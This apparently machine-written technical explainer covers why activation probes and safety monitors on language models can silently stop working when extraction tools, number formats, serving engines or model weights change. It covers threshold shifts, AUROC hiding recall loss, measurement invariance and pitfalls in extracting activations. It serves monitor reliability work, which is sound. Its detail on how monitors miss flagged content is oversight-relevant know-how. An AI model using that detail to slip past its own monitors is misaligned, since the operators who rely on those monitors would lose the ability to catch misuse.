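# Stability of Interpretability Probes and Monitors When Activation Measurement Tools Change

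## How a probe reads a model, and what can change between two readings

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. The property might be that a user wants help with a cyber attack or that the model's reply is deceptive. A monitor is a probe with a threshold that an operator runs on live traffic to flag inputs or outputs.

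Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes the activations they read. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that their probes performed about as well as monitors built from medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. Developers have since put probes into production. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe at Anthropic that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In a month-long shadow deployment on production traffic starting in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second, larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building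 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that Google uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing Gemini.

A developer typically fits such a probe once, on data recorded with one set of tools. Later, the developer moves the model to a faster inference engine or a more compact number format, or trains it further, but leaves the probe unchanged. Whether the probe's output still means the same thing depends on which step of the calculation has changed.

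### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a user sends a model the prompt "How do I get into my neighbour's router?" The serving software wraps it in the model's chat format, and a tokenizer splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an integer code. The model looks up a starting vector for each code, a list of numbers of fixed length. Each layer then computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. This running sum is called the residual stream, and most probes read from it. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model common in probing work, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 activations in the residual stream, counting one per layer and token.

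The developer has to choose a read point, which consists of the layer, the place within the layer and the token position. The last token is a natural choice because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reads the final token of the formatted prompt, just after a given layer. McKenzie and colleagues read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, before the layer's normalising step, and got their best results by combining all the tokens. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) specifies the input to each of 32 layers, at either the last token of the user's payload or the last token of the whole prompt. This detail is necessary because the input to one layer is the same vector as the output of the layer before it, so "layer 16" can refer to different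 activations in two codebases.

Suppose the vectors have three numbers instead of 4,096, and the last token of the router prompt has the activation h = (4.0, −2.5, 12.0). The three coordinates differ in their usual size, so many probes first standardise them by subtracting each coordinate's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, which gives the vector x. The probe then multiplies each entry of x by the corresponding weight in w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, called the bias. The result, w·x + b, is the score.

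| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation h | 4.0 | −2.5 | 12.0 |
| Stored mean | 1.0 | −2.0 | 10.0 |
| Stored deviation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Standardised x | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Stored weight w | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| Product | 2.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 3.3, and adding the bias of −0.4 gives a score of 2.9. If the threshold is 2.0, the verdict is yes and the monitor flags the prompt. Some developers first pass the score through a logistic function, which turns 2.9 into a probability of about 0.95. The threshold is then written as a probability too, so no verdict changes.

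### Three kinds of reading

The toy probe is the most common kind of linear probe. Logistic regression chooses its weights by searching for the boundary that best separates positive from negative training examples. The probe in *Unread or Unenforced?* is a variant that uses the raw activation without standardising it, so its weights have to account for differences in scale between coordinates.

A difference-of-means probe finds its direction without a search, by subtracting the average activation of the negative class from that of the positive class. The score is the activation's projection onto that direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed this method as a probe, under the name "mass-mean probing", and found it about as accurate as logistic regression. However, its scores are on a different scale from the first probe's. If the toy positives average (3.0, −2.4, 11.0) and the negatives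 (0.0, −1.8, 9.5), the direction is (3.0, −0.6, 1.5) and the router prompt scores 31.5. The average negative scores 15.3, so a threshold of 2.0 carried over from the first probe would flag nearly everything. For this reason, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), who ran both methods on the same model in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, declined to compare them at any fixed threshold.

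The third kind of reading first passes the activations through another network, a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its training objective adds the squared error of the reconstruction to a penalty on the total size of the features (*How GPT learns layer by layer*, 2025). A monitor can then read the features instead of the raw activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) fits a linear probe on about a thousand of them. Spanioli and David (2026), in *GateWatch*, reduce each feature to on or off and join an average of 3.8 features per task with simple logic gates. Over 24 tasks on Gemma-2-9B, these rules reached a mean accuracy of 80.5%, about one point below probes that use all of the roughly 16,000 features. A person can read such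 a rule at a glance, but each feature in it has a cut-off, so a small numerical change near a cut-off can switch one of the rule's inputs on or off, whereas it would move a linear probe's score only slightly.

### Order and threshold

Two measures recur throughout the literature on monitors, and they can disagree badly. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, counting ties as half:

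AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of a randomly chosen positive example and a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives flagged when the threshold is set to wrongly flag a stated share of negatives, often 1% or 5%.

Suppose the toy probe scores three positive prompts at 2.9, 2.2 and 0.9, and four negative prompts at 1.4, 0.75, −0.3 and −1.1. The positive prompt scores higher in eleven of the twelve positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the operator tolerates no false alarms, the threshold cannot go below 1.4, and the probe catches two of the three positives. If the operator tolerates a false alarm on one negative in four, the threshold can drop to 0.75, and the probe catches all three.

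On real traffic, only a small false-positive rate is tolerable, so the recall that matters depends on the few highest-scoring negatives. These have little effect on AUROC, which averages over all pairs of positives and negatives. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data, but on the test data it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate. A change to the model can widen the gap between AUROC and recall. Across all the updates Duan tried, a high-stakes monitor lost a median of 0.014 in AUROC and 0.117 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

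The most extreme case is in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026), which monitored a tool-using agent for signs that it would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold Gao had locked in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao had wanted at least 40 positives and labels the result as under-supported, but a shortage of two is unlikely to explain catching none of 38. The two measures differ partly because Gao computed AUROC over single attempts and alarms over whole tasks with ten attempts each. If the attempts are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt compounds to 40% per task.

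### Everything in the monitor comes from one recording

The toy monitor consists of three means, three deviations, three weights, a bias and a threshold. All but the threshold come from the training activations. Bajwa and Poesio apply the training normalisation unchanged to every new input, and *HalluTracer* (2026) likewise takes a mean and a scale for each coordinate from the training sample. The threshold comes from scores on held-out examples, which the developer has normally recorded with the same tools as the training activations. It is also hard to estimate well. By Gao's formula, certifying with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms within 5% takes at least 59 independent negative examples, and a 1% limit takes at least 299.

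Any of these parts can become outdated on its own. Suppose a new tool takes the activation from a slightly different place, where the second coordinate is 0.75 higher for every prompt. The router prompt's activation is now (4.0, −1.75, 12.0). With the old mean and deviation, the second standardised entry becomes 0.5 instead of −1.0, and the score falls from 2.9 to 1.7, so the monitor no longer flags the prompt.

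Every other score falls by the same 1.2. The positives now score 1.7, 1.0 and −0.3, and the negatives 0.2, −0.45, −1.5 and −2.3. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 11/12, but at the stored threshold of 2.0 the monitor now catches none of the positives instead of two. The operator can restore all the old scores without changing the weights by replacing the stored mean of the second coordinate, −2.0, with its new value, −1.25. Choosing a new threshold from the new scores would also restore the verdicts. An evaluation that picks a new threshold each time will therefore miss this failure, even if it reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

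A production system may use the probe's score in more than one place. In the design by Cunningham and colleagues, the score determines which exchanges go to the second classifier. For those exchanges, the final score combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. If every probe score dropped by 1.2, fewer exchanges would reach the second classifier, and the final scores of those that did would fall by 0.66.

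### The kinds of change

A frozen probe keeps the same weights after the tools or the model change. These changes fall into a rough order by how much of the original measurement they preserve.

| Change | What differs in the second reading | What the two readings share |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction tool or read point | The software that copies out the activation, or the layer, place or token it copies from | The model and its arithmetic |
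| Batch size, number format or chip | Rounding, and the order in which the hardware adds numbers up | The trained model |
| Compressed weights | Each weight, rounded to fewer bits | The training and the architecture |
| Retrained weights | What the model has learned | The architecture and the length of the vectors |
| Different model or size | Potentially everything, including the length of the vectors | At most a similar way of representing the property |

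Developers often change tools because research code and serving code differ. The inference engine vLLM does not give access to activations by itself, as *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) points out, so a developer who fitted a probe with the Hugging Face library needs another way to extract them when serving the model with vLLM. Hugging Face and vLLM also arrange their data differently. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) has to index vLLM's two-dimensional arrays differently to get the last token. *Ekka* (2026), which diagnoses silent errors in inference software, has to join three separate Hugging Face outputs before comparing them with a single fused output in vLLM.

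The best-supported distinction is between compressing a model and retraining it. Duan froze probes for four properties on two models and counted how often an update lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more. Compression did so in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern on Qwen2.5-3B. Standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after the model had more training in refusing requests, and compression alone caused no comparable loss. Both results concern ranking, so they don't show whether a stored threshold works as well after compression as ranking does.

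The calculation may not be possible with a different model. If the new model's vectors have five numbers, the toy probe has no weights for two of them.

The order does not predict how much damage a particular change will do. A tool that reads the wrong token can ruin a monitor even if the model's weights stay the same, while in Duan's tests most fine-tuning barely affected the monitor for refusals. Several changes can also happen at once, as when a move from a research library to a serving engine brings a new extraction tool, batch size and number format, which it often does. The most harmful update Duan tested was also a combination, fine-tuning on top of a compressed model, which lowered probe performance by 0.05 or more in 54% of cases.

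## What it means for a reading to stay the same

After moving a model to a new serving engine, a developer may ask whether the monitor still works. This could mean any of six kinds of agreement between the old and new readings. The table lists them roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Level of agreement | What must match between the two readings | A use that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical numbers | Every bit of every activation | Tracking down a bug in an extraction tool |
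| Identical scores up to rounding | Each input's score, within the precision of the number format | Adding the score to another classifier's score |
| Identical verdicts | The yes or no for each input | Explaining later why the monitor flagged a particular exchange |
| Same error rates | Recall and false-positive rate at the stored threshold | Promising that the monitor catches a stated share of attacks |
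| Same order | Which of any two inputs scores higher | Sending the day's hundred highest-scoring exchanges to reviewers |
| Recoverable property | Whether a newly trained probe can still find the property | Claiming that the model represents the property at all |

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured several of these levels separately on the same pairs of runs. It counted the activations that matched bit for bit, measured how far apart the others were, and compared the probe's classifications example by example.

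Rounding differences change the toy probe's score only slightly. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 8 and 16, it can represent only multiples of 0.0625. If a new batch size moves the third coordinate of the router prompt by one such step, from 12.0 to 12.0625, the score rises from 2.9 to about 2.908, and the monitor flags the prompt either way. The same step would push a prompt scoring 1.995 over the threshold of 2.0. If two sets of scores differ only by rounding, the monitor therefore flags the same prompts except near the threshold, and the scores rank prompts in the same order except for near-ties.

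The levels can't all be ranked by strictness. Identical verdicts guarantee identical error rates but not the same order, because inputs on the same side of the threshold can swap places. The same order doesn't guarantee identical verdicts either, as when all the toy monitor's scores fell by 1.2. The loosest level can hold even when a monitor fails. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and recovered most of the performance that the frozen probes had lost.

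### Measurement invariance

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure mental traits with tests, has a term for the property that a reading means the same thing under two measuring conditions: measurement invariance. The conditions can be two groups of people, two languages or two dates. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, illustrate it with a survey of attitudes toward immigration in Germany and the United States. Respondents rate on a seven-point scale how far they agree that their country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come. The researcher wants to measure the attitude behind the three answers, and models the answers as

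x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x is the list of answers and η is the attitude, a latent trait, which nobody can observe directly. Λ contains a loading for each question, which is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one unit. τ contains an intercept for each question, which is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε is the error. Suppose the word "support" suggests welfare payments to Americans and language classes to Germans. An American and a German with the same attitude would answer the second question differently, so its intercept would differ between the countries, and a comparison of national averages would mix differences in attitude with differences in how people interpret the wording.

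The formal definition comes from the psychometrician William Meredith in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, state it in terms of probability distributions. A measurement is invariant if, for every value of η and every group g,

F(x | η, g) = F(x | η)

Invariance means that once the researcher knows a person's trait, knowing their group does not help predict their answers. The groups can still score differently. Germans and Americans, for example, may differ in their attitudes, and invariance makes that difference interpretable.

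Researchers test the definition in stages. Configural invariance requires only that the same questions measure the same trait in each group, which is not enough to compare scores. Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a one-unit increase in the trait has the same effect on the answers in every group. Researchers can then compare, for example, how the attitude varies with age in the two countries. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need before they can compare average attitudes.

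### The three levels in a probe

For a probe, the two groups become two serving configurations, the questions become the coordinates of the activation, and η becomes the degree to which the property is present. Each coordinate j then has its own intercept τⱼ, loading λⱼ and error εⱼ. With the probe's weights wⱼ and bias b, the score s is

s = (b + Σ wⱼτⱼ) + (Σ wⱼλⱼ) η + Σ wⱼεⱼ

(The stored standardisation only changes the values of w and b.) The score thus has an intercept, a loading and an error of its own, and the three levels apply to it directly:

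- Configural invariance means that the probe still reads the same property from the same read point, so that more of the property gives a higher score on average.
- Metric invariance means that the property raises the score by the same amount as before. The gap between two prompts' scores is then comparable across the two configurations.
- Scalar invariance means that a given amount of the property also produces the same average score as before, so the stored threshold is still in the right place.

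The toy monitor's drop of 1.2 was a loss of scalar invariance alone, because the score's intercept fell but its loading didn't change.

Small changes to the coordinates can add up or cancel out. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, if each one moves the score by 0.0005 in the same direction, the score moves by about 2.0. If the directions are random, the typical total is 0.03, because the sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number. A systematic offset too small to notice in any one coordinate can therefore change the score more than larger random noise does.

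A fourth level, strict invariance, requires the error to have the same spread. Leitgöb and colleagues report that most applied studies don't test for it, since comparing group averages doesn't depend on it. A monitor does depend on it, because it judges each input separately and the error has no chance to average out. Suppose negatives have η = 0 and positives have η = 1, the score's loading is λ, and its error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's then has mean λ and standard deviation σ√2, which gives

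AUROC = Φ(λ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With λ = 2 and σ = 1, the AUROC is 0.92. With an intercept of zero and a threshold of 2, the monitor wrongly flags 2.3% of negatives. If a change of tools doubles σ, scalar invariance still holds, but the AUROC falls to 0.76 and the monitor wrongly flags 15.9% of negatives. The formula also shows that AUROC can miss a failure of metric invariance: if λ and σ both halve, it stays at 0.92.

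### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Invariance concerns two sets of readings. How much a user can conclude from the scores within one set depends on the type of scale. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve what the numbers mean.

An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, keeps its meaning under any change that preserves order. Users can tell that one mineral is harder than another, but not by how much. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, keeps its meaning when every reading is multiplied by the same positive number and a constant is added, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Users can compare differences, such as whether the temperature rose as much today as yesterday. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero. It keeps its meaning only under multiplication by a positive number,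 and users can tell that one rod is twice as long as another.

A probe's score is not on a ratio scale. Its zero point depends on the bias, which depends partly on how many positive and negative examples were in the training set, so a score of 2.9 does not indicate twice as much of the measured property as a score of 1.45. Treating the score as interval is easier to justify if the probe is a logistic regression, because the score is then the estimated log-odds of the positive class, and each additional point multiplies the estimated odds by about 2.7. However, that estimate may become inaccurate when the tools change, and a difference-of-means probe's score cannot be interpreted this way even before the change. Unless the estimated odds have been checked, it is safest to treat the score as ordinal.

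### Where a probe differs from a questionnaire

The analogy with questionnaires is weakest at η. Psychologists start with a theory of the trait and write questions to fit it. For the personality test that Sühr and colleagues describe, researchers posit five traits, write items for English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, collect answers, and use factor analysis to check that the items relate to the traits as intended. Sühr and colleagues argue that the scores lose this meaning when a language model takes the test, much as a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm might show a number although the robot has no pulse.

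A probe's developer usually has labelled examples but no comparable theory. Nobody designed the second coordinate to measure harmful intent, and there is no agreed unit for the amount of it in the router prompt. In practice, the property is whatever the labels in the training set have in common. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, distinguishes representational measurement, which assigns numbers that mirror relations between objects, as lengths mirror which of two rods is longer, from operational measurement, which aims to predict. A probe is mainly operational, so its developer can defend some arithmetic that Stevens's rules would forbid. For example, the developer can justify averaging an ordinal score over the tokens of a reply by showing that the average predicts the label better.

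Full invariance is rare in survey data, so survey researchers often settle for partial invariance, in which as few as two questions have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. They estimate the other questions' parameters separately for each group. A frozen probe can't be adjusted this way, because it applies its old weights to every coordinate, including those that have shifted.

The operator of a probe can run the same prompts under both configurations, whereas a survey comparing Germans with Americans must question different people in each group. If the label describes the prompt, η is the same in both readings, and any difference in the scores comes from the measurement. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats comparisons between model versions as questions of reliability and stability, and reserves measurement invariance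 for comparisons between groups or architectures. That is reasonable for a new engine or number format, where the operator can compare paired scores.

Retraining is harder to classify if the probe is supposed to detect a state of the model, such as whether its reply is deceptive, because the training may have changed both the state and how the activations represent it. Psychologists have the same difficulty when people fill in a questionnaire repeatedly. *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, a study of questionnaires repeated over six months, treats invariance over time as essential for interpreting a change in scores as a real change in the trait. A developer needs new labels for the retrained model's replies because the old labels describe the old model's behaviour.

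### Which statistics survive which change

Stevens's permitted changes apply to every number on the scale, including any threshold. For example, a household that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit also resets its thermostat from 20 to 68. A change of tools can convert a probe's scores in the same way, but it leaves the stored threshold unchanged. The table shows how this affects common statistics. "Can change" means that the statistic changes for some sets of scores, but not necessarily all.

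| Statistic | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number | Any strictly increasing map | Random noise | Reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between two scores | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Ratio of two differences | Same | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Verdicts and error rates at the stored threshold | Can change | Can change, unless the threshold is 0 | Can change | Can change | Can change |
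| Recall at a threshold reset to a fixed false-positive rate | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| AUROC | Same | Same | Same | Can change | Same if inputs swap places only within their class |
| Rank correlation between old and new scores | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Can fall | Falls |

Rank correlation compares how two readings order the same inputs and equals 1 when the order is identical. *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, part of an online framework for validating interpretability claims, uses it to judge a score for how faithfully a circuit (a subset of a model's components) reproduces the model's behaviour. It counts a correlation above 0.9 across tasks or models as strong invariance. This is not enough for a monitor with a stored threshold, because a constant shift can move readings across the threshold while leaving the correlation at 1. Such a monitor needs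 the framework's separate test of whether absolute scores are comparable.

The table's claim about AUROC and increasing maps has a short proof. Let f be a strictly increasing map, and let a be the score of a positive example and b the score of a negative example.

- If a > b, then f(a) > f(b).
- If a = b, then f(a) = f(b).
- If a < b, then f(a) < f(b).

The map f therefore preserves the order of every positive-negative pair, including ties. P(S⁺ > S⁻) and P(S⁺ = S⁻) don't change, so neither does AUROC, which depends only on them. Recall also stays the same if the threshold is reset from t to f(t), because the new threshold flags exactly the same inputs.

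The map has to be strictly increasing, because a map that merges different scores creates ties, which can change the AUROC. Rounding can create ties by accident. The logistic function is strictly increasing in theory, but bfloat16 can't represent any number between about 0.996 and 1. If a developer stores probabilities in that format, every score above about 6.2 becomes exactly 1, which erases the order among the most suspicious inputs.

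### Ten prompts, read twice

The next table gives scores for ten prompts. The first five are positive, and the threshold is 2.0. The first pair of columns shows scores before and after a change of tools that lowers every score by 1.2. The second pair shows a weaker probe on the same prompts, before and after a change that raises some scores and lowers others.

| Prompt | Label | Shift: before | Shift: after | Mixed: before | Mixed: after |
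|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | Positive | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | Positive | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | Positive | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 5 | Positive | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 6 | Negative | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | Negative | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 8 | Negative | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 9 | Negative | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | Negative | −0.9 | −2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

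Before the shift, the monitor classifies all ten prompts correctly. Afterwards it misses prompts 3, 4 and 5, and its accuracy falls to 70%. The AUROC is 1 both times because every positive still scores above every negative. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1.1 would restore the original classifications, and a threshold defined as a percentile of the current scores would have shifted with the scores.

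Before the change, the weaker probe misses prompt 5 and wrongly flags prompt 6. Afterward it gets both right, but misses prompt 4 and wrongly flags prompt 7. Its accuracy stays at 80%, its recall at four in five, its false-positive rate at one in five and its AUROC at 0.92, because the positives have the same five scores as before in a different order, and so do the negatives. Yet the monitor's decisions change on four of the ten prompts. No new threshold can restore the original decisions, since prompts 5 and 7 now score above prompts 4 and 6, which the monitor used to flag.

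The flip rate, the share of inputs whose verdict differs between two readings, exposes the change. If the monitor flags n₁₀ inputs only in the first reading and n₀₁ only in the second, out of n inputs in all, then

flip rate = (n₁₀ + n₀₁) / n

The flip rate is 3/10 after the constant shift and 4/10 after the mixed change. Computing it requires both verdicts for every input, but no labels. It can't be smaller than the change in accuracy, since each flip moves accuracy by at most 1/n. It can be much larger, and Khatri found that accuracy understated the share of changed verdicts by a factor of two to nine. Flips from yes to no and from no to yes are also worth reporting separately. After the constant shift, all three flips go from yes to no, as expected from an offset. After the mixed change, there are two in each direction.

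A low flip rate can be misleading when a monitor rarely flags anything, because two unrelated monitors would then agree on nearly every input. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the flip rate with the rate expected by chance. If the monitor flags a share p₁ of inputs in the first reading and p₂ in the second, two unrelated sets of verdicts would differ on a share q = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁), and

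κ = 1 − (flip rate) / q

A kappa of 1 means the verdicts are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than they would by chance. In both examples q is 0.5, so kappa is 0.4 after the constant shift and 0.2 after the mixed change.

Suppose a monitor flags 10 of 10,000 prompts in each of two readings, but only five prompts are flagged in both. Ten prompts change label, so the flip rate is only 0.1%, but kappa is about 0.50. Khatri's kappas stayed above 0.94, but those probes classified sentiment and spam, where positives are far more common than attacks are in most live traffic.

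## Checking that two tools record the same activation

When only the extraction tool changes, the new activations should match the old ones up to rounding. A larger difference usually means that the two tools recorded different quantities under the same name. Some of these mistakes obviously break a monitor, but others only make a probe seem slightly weaker.

### Layer numbers and the last layer

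The Hugging Face library returns one more set of activations than the model has layers. Klassert (2026) notes in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* that the first entry, entry 0, holds the token embeddings before any layer has processed them. So in Llama-3.1-8B, entry 17 is the output of the seventeenth layer, which is layer 16 in a zero-based count. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) drops the embedding entry and counts layers from zero.

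An error of one layer is easy to miss, because neighbouring points in the residual stream differ by only one layer's update. A frozen probe applied to the neighbouring point may still rank prompts fairly well. The developer can find the error by checking which of the old tool's 33 entries matches the new activation.

The last entry needs separate care. In Hugging Face's code for Qwen2 and Llama, Tsatsos found, the entries between the first and the last hold the raw residual stream, but the last one holds the output of the model's final normalisation. vLLM long gave no access to activations but now has a built-in feature for saving them, and it leaves the last layer's output unnormalised, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*. These models use a step called RMSNorm, which computes

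RMSNorm(h)ⱼ = gⱼhⱼ / √(m + ε)

Here m is the mean of the squared coordinates, gⱼ is a learned weight for coordinate j, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gⱼ is 1, the router prompt's activation shrinks from (4.0, −2.5, 12.0) to about (0.54, −0.34, 1.61), and the stored means and deviations no longer match its scale. The divisor also differs from token to token, so the error can change how prompts rank, and a new threshold won't fully correct that.

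### Two halves of one activation

vLLM and SGLang, another inference engine, save time by combining two operations: adding a layer's output to the running sum, and normalising the result for the next layer. When a layer finishes, the addition has not happened yet. The layer passes on its latest output and the running sum as two separate arrays, and a tool has to add them to get the residual stream. *ProbeX*, one developer's open-source repository for running frozen probes inside both engines, does this. Its sum at layer L, counting from zero, equals Hugging Face's entry L + 1.

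Suppose the router prompt's activation consists of a running sum of (3.6, −1.9, 11.5) and a latest output of (0.4, −0.6, 0.5). The table shows what happens if a tool records only one of them. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, and it equals 1 when the directions are identical.

| Recorded quantity | Cosine with the correct activation | Toy probe's score |
|---|---|---|
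| Both arrays, added | 1 | 2.9 |
| Running sum only | 0.999 | 1.6 |
| Latest output only | 0.80 | −4.3 |

With a threshold of 2.0, the monitor misses the prompt in both faulty cases, but the cosine gives a clear warning in only one.

ProbeX's developer reports a cosine of 0.9999 between its activations and Hugging Face's, and an AUROC of 0.994 on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that share alarming words. These figures make a large read-point error unlikely, but both checks could miss a small offset. Adding a constant to every score leaves AUROC unchanged, and a few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine. Tsatsos declined to interpret cosines between unscaled directions for this reason, after they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across training splits of one model. In the earlier toy example, the offset of 0.75 in the second coordinate changed the verdict, yet the cosine between the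 two activations is 0.998. Adding a fourth coordinate of 100 to both activations, which the probe ignores, would raise that cosine to 0.99997.

Inference engines also make it harder to run the extraction code. Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls each time a layer runs. To save time, vLLM and SGLang can record a sequence of GPU operations as a CUDA graph and replay it without going back to Python, so hooks don't run during the replay. The standard hook-based tool therefore turns the graphs off. In ProbeX's tests with one request at a time, this increased the time per output token by 194% in vLLM and 76% in SGLang. ProbeX instead puts a copying operation inside the graph, which added almost no time.

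### Weights rewritten on loading

TransformerLens, a research library for reading and editing activations, can rewrite a model's weights as it loads them. This preserves the model's predictions but can change its activations. The library's long-standing loading function rewrites the weights by default, and a separate function loads them unprocessed.

In models that use LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the library by default centres the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each activation's coordinates average zero. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, because LayerNorm subtracts the average anyway, but a frozen probe receives different inputs. The router prompt's coordinates average 4.5, so centring turns its activation into (−0.5, −7.0, 7.5) and raises its score from 2.9 to about 6.2. The score of a prompt with a different average would shift by a different amount,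 so centring can also change the order of prompts by score.

Llama and Qwen use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, so TransformerLens skips the centring for them. It can still move the learned weights gⱼ out of the normalising step and into the next layer. This doesn't affect a probe on the residual stream, but anyone using a probe on normalised activations has to account for the missing factor gⱼ.

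### Different tokens under the same name

Which token is last depends on the text that the tool gives the model. A chat template adds markers around each message, often a default system prompt, and sometimes a marker that opens the model's turn. Hugging Face's template function adds that opening marker only if the developer asks for it, whereas vLLM's chat interface adds it by default, so the two tools can read different final tokens from the same conversation. Tsatsos avoided this problem by using raw text with no template or start token, so that every model in a family saw the same tokens. However, a chat service would give those probes unfamiliar input.

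Start tokens cause a similar problem. Llama's tokenizer adds one, and so does its chat template, so a program that applies the template and then tokenizes the result in the usual way gets two. The extra token may barely affect a last-token probe, but it matters more for a probe that averages over the prompt, because the start token's activation is often far larger than the others. If it were 100 times the usual size, it would add five times the usual size to the average over a 20-token prompt.

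When a tool processes prompts of different lengths together, it may add padding tokens to the shorter ones. If it adds them on the right, the last position in a short prompt is padding. Tsatsos padded on the left so that the final positions held real tokens, and Klassert avoided padding by processing one sample at a time. The mistake of reading a padding token's activation is easy to recognise because it disappears when each prompt is run alone.

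The rule for combining tokens, called pooling, has to match as well. Tsatsos averaged the last eight activations, while Duan used only the final one. For a linear probe, averaging n activations and then scoring the result is the same as scoring each one and averaging the scores:

w·(Σxₜ / n) + b = Σ(w·xₜ + b) / n

The equality fails if the tool converts each score to a probability before averaging, or takes the maximum instead.

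Retraining a probe doesn't necessarily make up for a poorly chosen token. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) trained probes to predict when an irrelevant detail in a physics problem would lower a model's confidence in the correct answer. A probe trained on the last prompt token reached an AUROC of 0.760, while one trained on the token containing the irrelevant detail reached 0.617.

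### Saving the numbers

Mishra and colleagues estimated that storing activations from every layer of two models at two prompt positions could take up to 1.57 terabytes in float16, a 16-bit number format. Float16 is more precise than bfloat16 but can't represent finite values above 65,504. If a model running in bfloat16 produces a larger value, a tool that saves it as float16 may store infinity. The monitor's score then becomes infinite or undefined. An undefined score never counts as above the threshold, so the monitor neither flags the prompt nor raises an error. Saving in bfloat16 avoids this overflow but loses precision if the model computed in a more precise format.

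### Activations that the engine never computes

Many requests to a model begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt. Prefix caching saves the keys and values computed for that text, which the attention mechanism uses to carry information between tokens, and the engine reuses them for later requests. The cache doesn't include the residual-stream activations that a probe reads, and the engine doesn't compute them again, so an extraction tool finds nothing at the cached positions.

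Even when the whole prompt is cached, the engine must process the last token to predict the next one. A last-token probe therefore still works, and ProbeX's developer measured a cosine similarity of 0.99997 for its activations under caching. But a probe that reads earlier tokens gets almost no activations. On a test workload with shared prefixes, it missed 94.4% of the interior positions. Forcing the engine to recompute those positions restored the readings but cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

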